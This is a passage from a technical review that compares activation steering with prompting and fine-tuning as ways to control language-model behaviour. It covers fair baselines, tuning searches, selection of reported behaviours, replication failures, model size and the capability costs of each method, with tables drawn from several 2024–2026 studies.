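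Random vectors are also a useful baseline. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. They measured the log-probability of the sycophantic answer minus that of the honest one. On Qwen 3 32B, ten random vectors of the same length lowered this difference by 0.76 on average, and the reductions from the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger. Part of the effect on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction. On Gemma 2 27B, random vectors lowered the difference by only 0.15.

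When a study does include a prompt, the result depends on which prompt it uses. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write five prompts for each of 20 concepts and tested them with Gemma 3 27B on 100 questions. A judge model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the score is the average of the two.

| Concept | Average of five prompts | Best of five prompts |
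|---|---|---|
| Apathetic | 63.7 | 76.4 |
| Self-deprecating | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| Sycophantic | 77.6 | 83.9 |
| Professional | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| Average of all 20 concepts | 86.0 | 89.3 |

Robertson and colleagues use the average score of five prompts as their baseline because the same prompts supply the material for the steering vector. The average is also the score to expect from writing one prompt and never testing it. A developer who can try five prompts and keep one should care more about the best prompt's score. A steering vector that scored 70 for apathy would beat the average but not the best prompt.

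Even the best of five prompts may score well below what prompting can achieve. The self-deprecating prompts scored 88.5 for the concept but only 48.4 for coherence, so they probably pushed the model too hard, and a milder wording might have scored higher. Optimizing a prompt would take several rounds of drafting, scoring and rewording, which *AxBench* did not do. Wu and colleagues used scores to choose steering strengths but not prompts.

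### Unequal searches

Robertson and colleagues tested 50 combinations of steering layer and strength for each concept. With 100 questions per combination, one search requires 5,000 answers, while testing the five prompts requires 500. They include the prompt scores only for reference, since they think prompting and steering suit different uses. After the search, steering matched or beat the average prompt on some concepts and remained clearly below it on others.

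Steering is at a disadvantage when a study tunes it too little. Robertson and colleagues criticize studies, including *AxBench*, that fix one or a few layers for all concepts, because the best layer varies a lot between concepts. A low score at a fixed layer can mean that the vector is poor or that it was applied at the wrong layer.

A steering method can look much more successful when a study searches more settings. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors on 11 tasks and up to 36 models, and counted how often a function vector reached at least 90% of the accuracy of a prompt with five examples. With roughly the original settings, this happened in 20% of the combinations of model and task. The share rose to 52% when the search covered eight numbers of attention heads and eight strengths at every layer, which makes 2,048 settings for a model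 with 32 layers.

Searches that need fewer trials would reduce the imbalance. Robertson and colleagues measured how well the activation differences from separate prompts and questions agree in direction at each layer, then searched only the 15 layers with the best agreement. The average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2, though the restriction noticeably worsened results for 8 of 60 model-concept pairs. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains the steering strength together with the vector, so the strength needs no search afterward. The training settings still need tuning, but only once for a given layer of a model.

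### Choosing and scoring on the same questions

Searching for the best setting also inflates the score if the researcher reports results on the same questions used to choose it. Suppose a vector works equally well at 14 strengths. At each strength, half of the answers get the top *AxBench* score of 2 and the other half get 0, so the true average is 1. If the researcher tries every strength on the same five questions and reports the best average, that average will probably be above 1 by chance.

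At any one strength, the chance that all five answers get a 2 is 1/32, or about 3%. If the results at each strength are independent, the chance that at least one of the 14 looks perfect is

1 − (31/32)¹⁴ ≈ 0.36

On average, the luckiest strength gets 4.3 of its five answers right, for a score of 4.3 × 2 / 5 = 1.72. An equally good prompt, tested once, averages 1. A prompt that succeeds on 80% of questions averages 1.6, still below the vector's inflated score.

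If the researcher tests the chosen strength on five new questions, its expected score drops back to 1, because the luck that made it look best doesn't affect the new answers. *AxBench* used separate questions for choosing and scoring. If the researcher used the same 100 questions for both, the inflation would shrink to about 0.17. Inflation is usually smaller in practice than in this example, because some strengths really are better than others and neighboring strengths tend to produce similar answers. A held-out set removes only the gain that comes from luck. Any real improvement from the search remains, and so does the advantage over a prompt that nobody tuned.

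Robertson and colleagues use the same 100 questions for both selection and scoring, so they call their best-of-five prompt score an optimistic upper bound. The same applies to their steering scores, which are the best of 50 trials. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) explains in its appendix that it reports the best of several strengths for each competing steering method, separately for each model and task. Choosing by task can hide a conflict between tasks, and a developer who steers for truthfulness can't switch strengths whenever a user asks for something else. On two of the four models, raising the strength of one method, ODESteer, sharply lowered its win rate on UltraFeedback, a test of general answer quality.

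*When is Your LLM Steerable?* describes an even more generous procedure, which tries every steering strength on every request and counts a success if any of them works. This gives an upper limit on the success rate that choosing the strength for each request could achieve. To reach that limit in a product, the developer would have to generate and judge several answers to each request.

Kelkar and colleagues warn that choosing a steering strength on test data "would inflate the results", and they split their questions into halves for tuning and testing. They repeated this with several random splits but then used one strength for all of them, so 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test had also been used for tuning in another split. They disclose the overlap but have not measured its effect.

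Ding and colleagues are stricter about tuning. They choose one strength per method on separate calibration questions and keep it for every later test, including tests of general ability and of altered prompts. However, their only baseline is the unsteered model.

### Which behaviors get reported

A method can also look better than it is if researchers mainly report the behaviors that respond to it. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) counted papers that tried to control different types of concepts by editing a model's activations or related weights. Its table adds up to 107 successes and 14 failures, though some papers may be counted under several types. For language and style, content, and grammatical features, it lists 24 successes and no failures.

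The 88% success rate could be inflated if researchers picked behaviors that seemed easy or left failures unpublished. The survey found a similar bias in comparisons of methods. Several papers that introduced trained vectors reported that these outperformed vectors computed from activations, while papers that introduced computed vectors seldom tested them against trained ones.

Broader tests gave less favorable results. While Panickssery and colleagues had reported on seven behaviors, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested CAA on a much wider range. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 blog post by researchers who had worked on several of the re-evaluations, many behaviors didn't respond at any layer or strength, and for some the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. A study of a few chosen behaviors could miss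 both problems. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) ran CAA on 36 datasets, which is closer to what a reader needs to judge how often the method works.

In the abstract of their role-vector study, Kelkar and colleagues report that selected "critical" roles achieved 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen, averaged over three roles. The abstract leaves out two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, which the paper covers in its text and appendix. Both reduced sycophancy on both models, but this required adding the vector on Gemma and subtracting it on Qwen. A role's name therefore does not reliably predict which way its vector works.

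### What failed to replicate

The post draws on three re-evaluations, the first being the wider test of CAA. In the second, Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors and in-context vectors each worked only on certain kinds of tasks. In the third, Pres and colleagues re-ran CAA on open-ended answers and found weaker effects than multiple-choice tests had suggested. For example, their corrigibility vector lowered the rescaled log-likelihood by 0.04 for answers that refused changes, but also by 0.01 for answers that accepted them. The post attributes part of the problem to researchers testing each new method on their own datasets.

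Da Silva and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on more models, including experiments with DoLa. DoLa compares the next-token probabilities computed from the last layer with those from an earlier layer and favors tokens whose probability has risen. It is related to activation steering, but it changes the output probabilities and not the activations.

The original study of DoLa tested only the first generation of Llama models. It reported that the share of probability Llama 7B gave to correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original calculation had added up raw scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. With this corrected, the share under DoLa was 0.52, still a substantial gain. But of nine other models, only Pythia 6.9B improved clearly.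 Even with the settings that gave the highest accuracy, Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.44 to 0.39. Reporting the best setting tends to make a method look better, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these failures.

Function vectors failed in almost half of the combinations of model and task, even after the long search. Task vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in 35% of combinations, although they worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion weights. Todd and colleagues had built GPT-J's function vectors from 10 attention heads, but Mistral 7B's vector for naming capitals needed 128 heads to have an effect and kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. The assumption that a few heads carry a task therefore doesn't hold for every model. Da Silva and colleagues tested several explanations for the differences between models, such as architecture and training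 stages, but could not confirm any.

### Whether a prompt is a fair baseline

Jørgensen and Hansen make the opposite complaint, that a prompt baseline "can seem unfair" because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Prompting benefits from this extensive training, while a steering vector relies on a direction that nobody trained the model to respond to. If a study is testing whether an SAE feature represents baseball, losing to a prompt is weak evidence against it. Random vectors and vectors from other methods are better baselines for that test.

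Jørgensen and Hansen also concede that the prompt baseline matters for most practical applications. A developer who wants a less sycophantic chatbot has to choose a method, and the model already comes with instruction training at no extra cost. Steering often benefits from this training too. Robertson and colleagues compute their vectors from answers that the model writes under instructions, and Ye and colleagues got their best vectors from activations recorded just after the model reads an instruction.

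### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison meant to guide a developer's choice should meet several conditions:

- Each method gets the same search budget, counted in generated answers. If steering may try 50 combinations of layer and strength, the researcher should also try 50 prompts. Fine-tuning needs a comparable search over its training settings, since a search over learning rates seems to have helped LoRA a good deal on *AxBench* concepts.
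- The researcher chooses prompts, layers, strengths and training settings on one set of questions and reports scores on another.
- The chosen strength stays the same in every test, including tests of side effects.
- The list of behaviors and models is final before testing begins, and the results include all of them.
- The unsteered model and random vectors of the same length serve as controls.

*AxBench* meets some of these conditions. It does not tune its prompts, which helps steering, and it steers at fixed layers, which helps prompting, so prompting's true lead on those concepts could be larger or smaller than the published one.

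## How the target, model size and instruction tuning change the result

Two fair comparisons can give different results for steering if they test different behaviors or models. Even with the same model, a developer who wants more enthusiastic answers may need a different method from one who needs every answer to contain a certain word.

### From a general intent to a required phrase

To measure the effect of a target's specificity, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built SteerEval, a benchmark with three domains: personality, sentiment and language features. Each domain has targets at three levels. The first level states a general intent, the second a manner of carrying it out, and the third a phrase that the answer must contain. For example:

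| Level | Personality | Sentiment | Language features |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intent | Show autonomy | Show high enthusiasm | Be more redundant |
| Manner | Present decisions as one's own choice | Use celebratory emphasis | Restate a point right after making it |
| Required phrase | "self-authored" | "hooray" | "(i.e.," |

Each domain has eight targets per level, 72 in total. A language model wrote the targets, 105 questions for each, and two answers to every question. One answer fits the target and the other does the opposite, with as few words changed as possible. Annotators then reviewed the material. For each target, 70 questions were for training, five for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. GPT-4.1 mini graded concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 4, and the score is again the harmonic mean of the three.

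Xu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and steered each model at one fixed layer. They compared a prompt with only an instruction (zero-shot), a prompt with three worked examples (three-shot), DiffMean vectors, and vectors trained with RePS, the preference method. The table shows scores averaged over the three domains.

| Model | Level | No control | Zero-shot prompt | Three-shot prompt | DiffMean | RePS |
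|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | General intent | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Gemma | Manner | 1.18 | 3.21 | 3.22 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Gemma | Required phrase | 0.07 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Qwen | General intent | 0.83 | 2.75 | 3.08 | 2.69 | 2.79 |
| Qwen | Manner | 0.92 | 2.84 | 3.36 | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| Qwen | Required phrase | 0.06 | 3.11 | 3.27 | 0.14 | 1.01 |
| Llama | General intent | 0.94 | 2.85 | 3.33 | 2.68 | 2.87 |
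| Llama | Manner | 0.96 | 3.12 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| Llama | Required phrase | 0.07 | 2.72 | 3.21 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Steering and zero-shot prompting score about the same on all three models when the target is a general intent. Prompting does better when the target is manner. When the target is a specific phrase, DiffMean has no more effect than no steering. RePS vectors sometimes produce the phrase, but their scores are between a third and two thirds of prompting's.

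Whether prompting and RePS tie at the top level depends on the prompt. Adding three worked examples to the prompt barely helps on Gemma, but it puts prompting ahead of RePS by 0.29 on Qwen and 0.46 on Llama. In a separate test with up to 16 examples, most of the gain on the two broader levels came from the first few. Adding examples usually helped less at the phrase level and sometimes hurt.

Steering can also do poorly on general targets. Xu and colleagues built a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, with targets such as drawing conclusions only from stated premises. At this domain's most general level, zero-shot prompting averaged 3.26 across the three models, RePS 2.24 and DiffMean 1.82. The averages in the text of their paper include this domain, which lowers DiffMean's average on Gemma at that level from 3.00 to 2.76.

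### Why phrases are hard to steer

The DiffMean scores for required phrases are close to the unsteered ones because the search for a steering strength mostly failed. On Gemma, it chose a strength of 1, the lowest value in the paper's lists, for 18 of the 24 phrases. If no strength produces the phrase on the five validation questions, every strength scores about zero and the search can't tell which is best. The resulting answers were nearly as fluent and relevant as unsteered ones, and just as unlikely to contain the phrase.

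Stronger steering doesn't seem to fix the low concept grades for phrases. Xu and colleagues found that these grades often stayed low even when the vector was strong enough to damage the rest of the answer. A steering vector makes the same change at every token, but a phrase like "self-authored" belongs in only one or two places. A prompt contains the phrase, so attention can copy it where it fits. Training the vector helps, perhaps because a RePS vector can learn to raise the probability of particular words, whereas DiffMean only measures the average difference between two sets of answers.

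The judge probably didn't cause the collapse. Xu and colleagues compared its concept grades with human grades on 432 answers and found a correlation of 0.83 for general intents and 0.95 for phrases, which are easier to check. The fixed layer may have contributed, and Xu and colleagues don't claim to have found the best settings for the narrower targets.

Specificity may help explain why prompting won so clearly on *AxBench*, whose machine-written SAE labels tend to be narrow, but *AxBench* and SteerEval also differ in other ways. *AxBench* asks a model to work a concept into an answer about something else, while SteerEval's questions come from the same domain as the target and leave room for it. SteerEval's paired training answers are also almost identical except for the target, so DiffMean has fewer irrelevant differences to pick up. DiffMean roughly equals RePS on SteerEval's two broader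 levels, but on *AxBench* it scored less than half as high as a trained vector. This fits the suspicion that the *AxBench* examples put DiffMean at a disadvantage.

### Measuring specificity from activations

Robertson and colleagues define specificity without reference to levels of description. Their measure, which they call granularity, depends on whether a concept has the same direction in the activations whatever the question. For each concept, they combined five pairs of prompts, one asking for the concept and one for its opposite, with 100 questions. This gave 500 difference vectors at each layer. They then computed

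granularity = (average similarity of differences that share a question) / (average similarity of all differences)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose there are two pairs of prompts and two questions, and both pairs give the difference (1, 0) for the first question and (0, 1) for the second. Of the six possible pairings of these four differences, the two that share a question have a similarity of 1 and the other four have a similarity of 0, so the average is 1/3 and the granularity is 3. The mean difference, (0.5, 0.5), is 45 degrees away from the right direction for either question. If all four differences were identical, the granularity would be 1 and the mean would suit both questions.

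Real values are much closer together, from about 0.7 to 1.3 in the three models Robertson and colleagues tested. A value below 1 means the wording of the prompts changes the direction more than the question does.

On Gemma 3 27B, they searched for the best layer and strength for each of 20 concepts. Splitting the concepts into halves by granularity gives these average scores out of 100:

| Concepts | Best steering | Average of five prompts | Best of five prompts |
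|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with the lowest granularity | 88.6 | 86.1 | 89.5 |
| 10 with the highest granularity | 85.8 | 85.9 | 89.1 |

Steering beat the average prompt on seven concepts in the first group, such as sycophancy and moralizing, and on three in the second. It fell furthest behind on evil, by 5.8 points, and on mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, by 4.2. Robertson and colleagues conclude that steering can match or pass prompting on low-granularity concepts after a search, but remains well below it on high-granularity ones. The averages support a weaker claim, since steering loses its lead in the second group but still ties with the average prompt.

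The best of the five prompts beat steering on 17 of the 20 concepts. The steering scores are also optimistic, because they are the best results over several ways of building the vector. Steering gained most over the average prompt on apathy, self-deprecation, sycophancy and the use of numbers, the four concepts for which the prompted answers were least coherent. Those gains may therefore come as much from prompts that overdid the behavior as from good vectors.

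Across all three models, the correlation between granularity and the best steering score was −0.46, so granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Granularity also doesn't always match what people would ordinarily call "specific". On Gemma 3 27B, talking about cryptography has one of the lowest values and talking about economics one of the highest, though neither topic is obviously narrower. None of the 20 concepts is a phrase the model must include, so the study didn't test the kind of target on which steering failed in SteerEval.

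*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) links steering success to whether a model encodes a concept linearly, in directions that line up with its output step. Across 24 families of two-sided concepts in five models, a measure of this alignment correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest change in probability that steering could produce. DiffMean, which steers along the difference between two means, fails when the activations encode a concept only nonlinearly, because that direction then has little to do with the output. The study measured probabilities of target tokens, so its results are weaker evidence about the quality of written answers.

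### Small and large models

Model size affects prompting as well as steering. The broadest evidence comes from *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), which tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion weights. The models summarized conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and Braun and colleagues tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, measured with word lists and trained classifiers. For sentiment, for example, they computed DiffMean vectors from 100 pairs of texts and compared steering with these vectors to adding a phrase to the request, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints".

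The table gives the averages for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, on news articles. Higher scores mean more focus on the chosen topic, more positive sentiment (on a scale from −1 to 1) and more complex language.

| Property | Steering, −2 | Steering, −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, +1 | Steering, +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
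| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Complexity | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

(For complexity, the encouraging prompt and positive strengths are meant to produce simpler language.) The prompts barely changed the topic score, while steering raised it from 0.02 to 0.25. For sentiment, a strength of 1 in either direction had about the same effect as a prompt, and a strength of 2 had a much larger one. Prompting was better only at making the language more complex. Steering's lead on this model therefore depends partly on using strengths of 2, and the text got considerably worse at higher strengths.

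On larger models, steering and prompting gave about equal control. Braun and colleagues found that both worked better as models grew, but prompting improved more. They suggest that a large model's additional layers can absorb the steering edit without disrupting the text, and larger models did stay coherent at steering strengths that ruined small models' output.

Steering can become more effective as models get larger and still lose its advantage over prompting. Suppose a prompt shifts a sentiment score by 0.3 on a small model and 0.7 on a large one, while a steering vector shifts it by 0.5 and 0.7. The vector's effect grows by 0.2, but its lead over the prompt falls from 0.2 to zero. A study that tests only steering would correctly report that large models are easier to steer, while a study that compares the two methods would correctly report that steering loses its advantage on large models.

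Braun and colleagues tested one fixed phrase per direction for prompting but a range of strengths for steering, so better wording might have reduced steering's lead on the small model. They also chose the steering layers by rule of thumb and used only DiffMean, which may have held steering back. *AxBench* shows the same trend with model size, since prompting improved a lot between the 2B and 9B Gemma models and ReFT-r1 did not. But steering was already behind prompting on the 2B model, so steering does not always win on small models.

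Model size alone is also a poor predictor of steering quality. Robertson and colleagues' best steering scores, averaged over 20 concepts, were 74.6 on Gemma 2 2B, 87.2 on Gemma 3 27B and 78.0 on Llama 3.3 70B. The three models come from different families or generations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The search for the best settings may also have been less thorough on the 70B model, because it got the same 50 trials as the others but has about 80 layers to choose from. Restricting that search to the most promising layers raised the best score by 0.8 points on average, which suggests that the full search had missed some good settings.

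### Concept vectors at every layer

Fixing the layer in advance, or searching for it, becomes less important if the edit covers all of them. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of a paper that appeared in *Science* in 2026, compute a concept vector for every layer and add them all. They train a nonlinear classifier at each layer to recognize the concept, with as few as 64 labeled prompts. For each prompt, they calculate the gradient g of the classifier's prediction, a vector pointing in the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. They then compute

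M = (g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ) / n

and use the main direction of M, its top eigenvector, as the concept vector. If the gradients for two prompts are (3, 0) and (0, 1), M has 4.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the vector is (1, 0), the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. The classifier itself may be nonlinear, but the edit is still an ordinary addition, h → h + αc, with one vector c per layer.

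Beaglehole and colleagues steered models toward Shakespearean English, particular human and programming languages, and combinations of concepts, and report that earlier contrastive methods failed on some of these. Their one result about model size comes from TruthGen, a test of recognizing untruthful text. Detectors built from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B beat a prompted GPT-4o, but those built from Llama 3.1 8B did not. This suggests that the larger model represents truthfulness in a way that is easier to detect, but it is weak evidence about steering, because vectors that detect a concept well often steer poorly.

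Comparing models of different sizes also requires a common scale for steering strength, because the typical length of an activation differs between models and between layers. *From Stories to Features* (2026) scales each vector to the average length of the activations at its layer, so a strength of 0.25 adds a vector a quarter as long as a typical activation in any model. The study steered models from three families on 1,035 pairs of opposite features, using strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. For Braun and colleagues, a strength of 1 instead adds the average difference between their positive and negative examples.

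### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning should help prompting the most, because it trains a model to follow written instructions. Given the prompt "Do not flatter the user", a base model may continue the text, perhaps with more rules, instead of following it. But SteerEval, *From Stories to Features* and the search study by Robertson and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effects of size and model family.

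Steering can work without instruction tuning. Todd and colleagues got function vectors to work on GPT-J, a base model. They compared the vectors with a prompt containing ten examples, which a base model can use because it was trained to continue patterns in text. Few-shot prompting is therefore the natural baseline for base models, and a written instruction is a much easier one for a steering method to beat.

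Instruction tuning might make steering easier, since many of the best vectors come from models that are following an instruction, but some training makes it harder. Braun and colleagues found that a toxicity vector had almost no effect on Llama 8B until the strength reached about 2, where the text started to break down into repeated toxic words. Sentiment changed smoothly at much smaller strengths. They think safety training is the likely reason, and they saw the same pattern in all their models. But a toxic news summary is unusual text for any model, so their explanation needs to be tested on versions of the same models without safety training.

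To measure the effect of instruction tuning, researchers would need to run the same instructions, few-shot prompts and vector recipe on the base and tuned versions of one model. Suppose tuning raised the score for written instructions from 0.4 to 1.0 and the score for steering from 0.5 to 0.7. Steering would have improved but gone from 0.1 ahead of instructions to 0.3 behind, even though the model's size stayed the same. Larger models are also often better at following instructions, so without such a test, some of the effect that researchers attribute to size could depend on tuning.

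### Above 70 billion parameters

The largest models tested by Braun, Robertson, Beaglehole and their colleagues have 70 billion weights, and the largest in SteerEval has 9 billion. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not published, but did not set out to compare steering with prompting. Braun and colleagues' results up to 70 billion weights give some reason to expect prompting to continue to work well on larger models, but they don't establish how well steering would work there. Researchers outside the companies that own the largest commercial models usually can't edit those models' activations, so evidence on steering at larger sizes would have to come from those companies or from larger open models.

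## What each method costs in capability and fluency

A method can produce the intended behavior and still make the model worse at other things. A model steered toward a topic may start failing arithmetic problems or repeating the same phrase. Prompting and fine-tuning have side effects too, but adding a vector at every token tends to hurt performance more than a prompt does on the same tests. Several remedies published in 2026 edit activations at fewer tokens, or fewer activation values per token.

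### Why steering damages unrelated abilities

Training adjusts each layer to the activations that earlier layers usually produce. A large steering vector moves activations outside that range, so later layers may turn them into poor predictions.

A large steering vector also weakens the information already in the activation. Many models, including Llama and Qwen, rescale each activation to a roughly standard length before a layer uses it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it. If the vector has length 5, the sum has length 11.2, and rescaling shrinks the original part to 89% of its size without steering. The original part shrinks to 71% with a vector of length 10 and 32% with one of length 30.

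Two steering vectors of the same length can do very different amounts of harm depending on their direction, though most steering methods implicitly treat them as equally harmful. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines collateral damage as the expected unintended shift toward directions other than the target. Across six benchmarks on Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, accuracy fell as average collateral damage rose, with a correlation below −0.9.

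Steering usually adds the vector at every token, so errors can build up over an answer. Later tokens attend to keys and values computed from the altered activations, and each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. If steering had a 1% chance of causing a mistake at each token, 99% of one-token answers would be free of mistakes, but only about 13% of 200-token solutions to math problems would be, and a single mistake could spoil the answer.

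### From no effect to repetition

Braun and colleagues steered summaries at eleven strengths between −5 and 5. Strengths between −1 and 1 had little effect on the topic score. Larger ones clearly raised it, but at a strength of 5 the text broke down and the score fell.

Quality declined in two stages. At high steering strengths, the models invented facts that suited the target. A summary steered toward optimism might, for example, mention new jobs that the article does not. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, probably because a writer can simplify an article's wording without changing its content. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector. The strength at which quality began to fall depended on the behavior. In Llama 8B, the summaries' similarity to human-written ones held steady at sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 but dropped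 substantially at toxicity strengths above 1.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests why text becomes repetitive when steering is too strong. In one experiment, multiplying a single entry of an attention head's activation by larger and larger factors made the model's next-token probabilities converge on a distribution specific to that entry. A steering vector that is much too strong may similarly determine the next word almost regardless of the context.

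Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, can easily miss repetition. It is low when another model can easily predict the text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, point out that repeated text is very predictable, so broken output can look fluent. They found that the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words (0.25 for "happy happy happy happy"), agreed better with fluency grades than perplexity did.

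### Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first studies to systematically measure how steering affects capability. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and political views, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research. Accuracy changed little at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers called the range a "sweet spot" and were surprised that all 29 features shared it.

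The appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes an example with a feature for awareness of gender bias. The model was asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some using "she" and some using "he". At a steering strength of 5, it wrote one ending, using "she", and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it ignored the request and rambled about women in elementary teaching.

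Features also had effects outside their labeled subject, even within the moderate range. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by 3.9%. One of the more useful features, for presenting multiple perspectives, lowered the overall bias score by about 3% at a strength of 5 without reducing accuracy on BBQ.

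Prompts had unintended effects as well. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts that ranged from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition. Across these prompts, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. They did not measure how the prompts affected MMLU scores, so the study does not show whether steering reduced capability more than prompting did.

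Braun and colleagues' later results for toxicity and sentiment suggest that the moderate range depends on the behavior. It also depends on the test, because errors have little chance to build up in short answers, such as those to MMLU questions.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same tests

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* most directly compares how much each method reduces capability. It tested models on shortened versions of MMLU and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) while using each method to try to work *AxBench* concepts into the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 concepts, and the three-part *AxBench* score on GSM8K. Both steering vectors in the table come from preference training on pairs of answers. One is applied at every token and the other at only four tokens of the prompt.

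| Model | Measure | No control | Prompt | Vector, every token | Vector, four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 54.0 | 53.7 | 37.8 | 51.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 79.0 | 61.0 | 5.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Steering score | – | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.0 | 62.1 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 93.0 | 88.6 | 4.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Steering score | – | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
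| Qwen 2.5 32B | MMLU | 74.0 | 63.8 | 39.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | GSM8K | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Steering score | – | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

Adding the vector at every token removed almost all ability to solve the multi-step arithmetic problems in GSM8K, but lowered MMLU scores by only 16 to 35 points. This is consistent with errors building up over an answer. Prompting had the smallest loss in every row and the highest steering score. Its loss on GSM8K shrank from 18 points on the smallest model to 4 on the largest, but its loss on MMLU was close to zero on the smallest model and 10 to 12 points on the other two.

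Some of the loss in this test is hard to avoid because a model that has to mention baseball while doing arithmetic has two tasks. Braun and colleagues used prompts that asked for a property of the summary itself, and found that prompting had a negligible effect on quality. But their prompts added only a phrase to the request, so the result is weak evidence about long system prompts, which may contain many instructions that conflict with one another or with the task.

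The table has no fine-tuned model. Macocco and colleagues compared prompting and LoRA fine-tuning with three steering methods on 60 concepts, such as particular colors. They measured fluency and relevance but didn't test knowledge or arithmetic. The steering methods were CAA; ITI, which takes its vectors from classifiers; and Linear AcT, which learns a linear map that makes activations resemble those from texts about the concept. The models had between 0.6 and 14 billion weights.

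Whenever steering made a model express a concept strongly, its answers became clearly less fluent and less relevant, partly because of repetition. Prompting and LoRA were better than steering at adding a concept but worse at removing toxicity. Steering also worked much worse on instruction-tuned models than on their base versions, which supports the suspicion that instruction tuning explains part of prompting's lead.

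Fine-tuning can harm a model in ways that these measures miss. Because it changes the weights for every input, the model may lose abilities that the new training examples do not use, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It can weaken safety training in the same way. Macocco and colleagues trained LoRA for only 30 steps on 400 sentences per concept, so their fluency scores do not show how much harm training for longer would do.

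### Vectors for prompt tokens only

The last column of the table covers PrOSV, a steering method that *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* introduced in May 2026. It adds a trained vector to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt and makes no edits while the model writes its answer. The edited tokens still influence the answer through attention.

Editing more tokens lowered the overall score. In a test with ten concepts on Qwen 2.5 32B, editing the four tokens gave a concept grade of 1.33 out of 2 and an overall score of 1.16. Editing every token of the prompt gave the highest concept grade, 1.58, but an overall score of 0.88. Applying a vector at every token, including those of the answer, gave an overall score of 0.93.

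PrOSV reduced GSM8K accuracy by 18 to 29 points, compared with 73 to 90 for the vector applied at every token. On the two Gemma models, part of this advantage may come from weaker steering, because editing four tokens in an arithmetic prompt of about 1,000 had less effect on the concept than applying a vector at every token. On Qwen, PrOSV had both the higher steering score and the higher accuracy.

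PrOSV beat prompting on the 2B and 32B models with the short *AxBench* requests, but prompting gave better control and accuracy on all three models with the longer arithmetic prompts. PrOSV's scores on the Wizwand leaderboard come from the same study.

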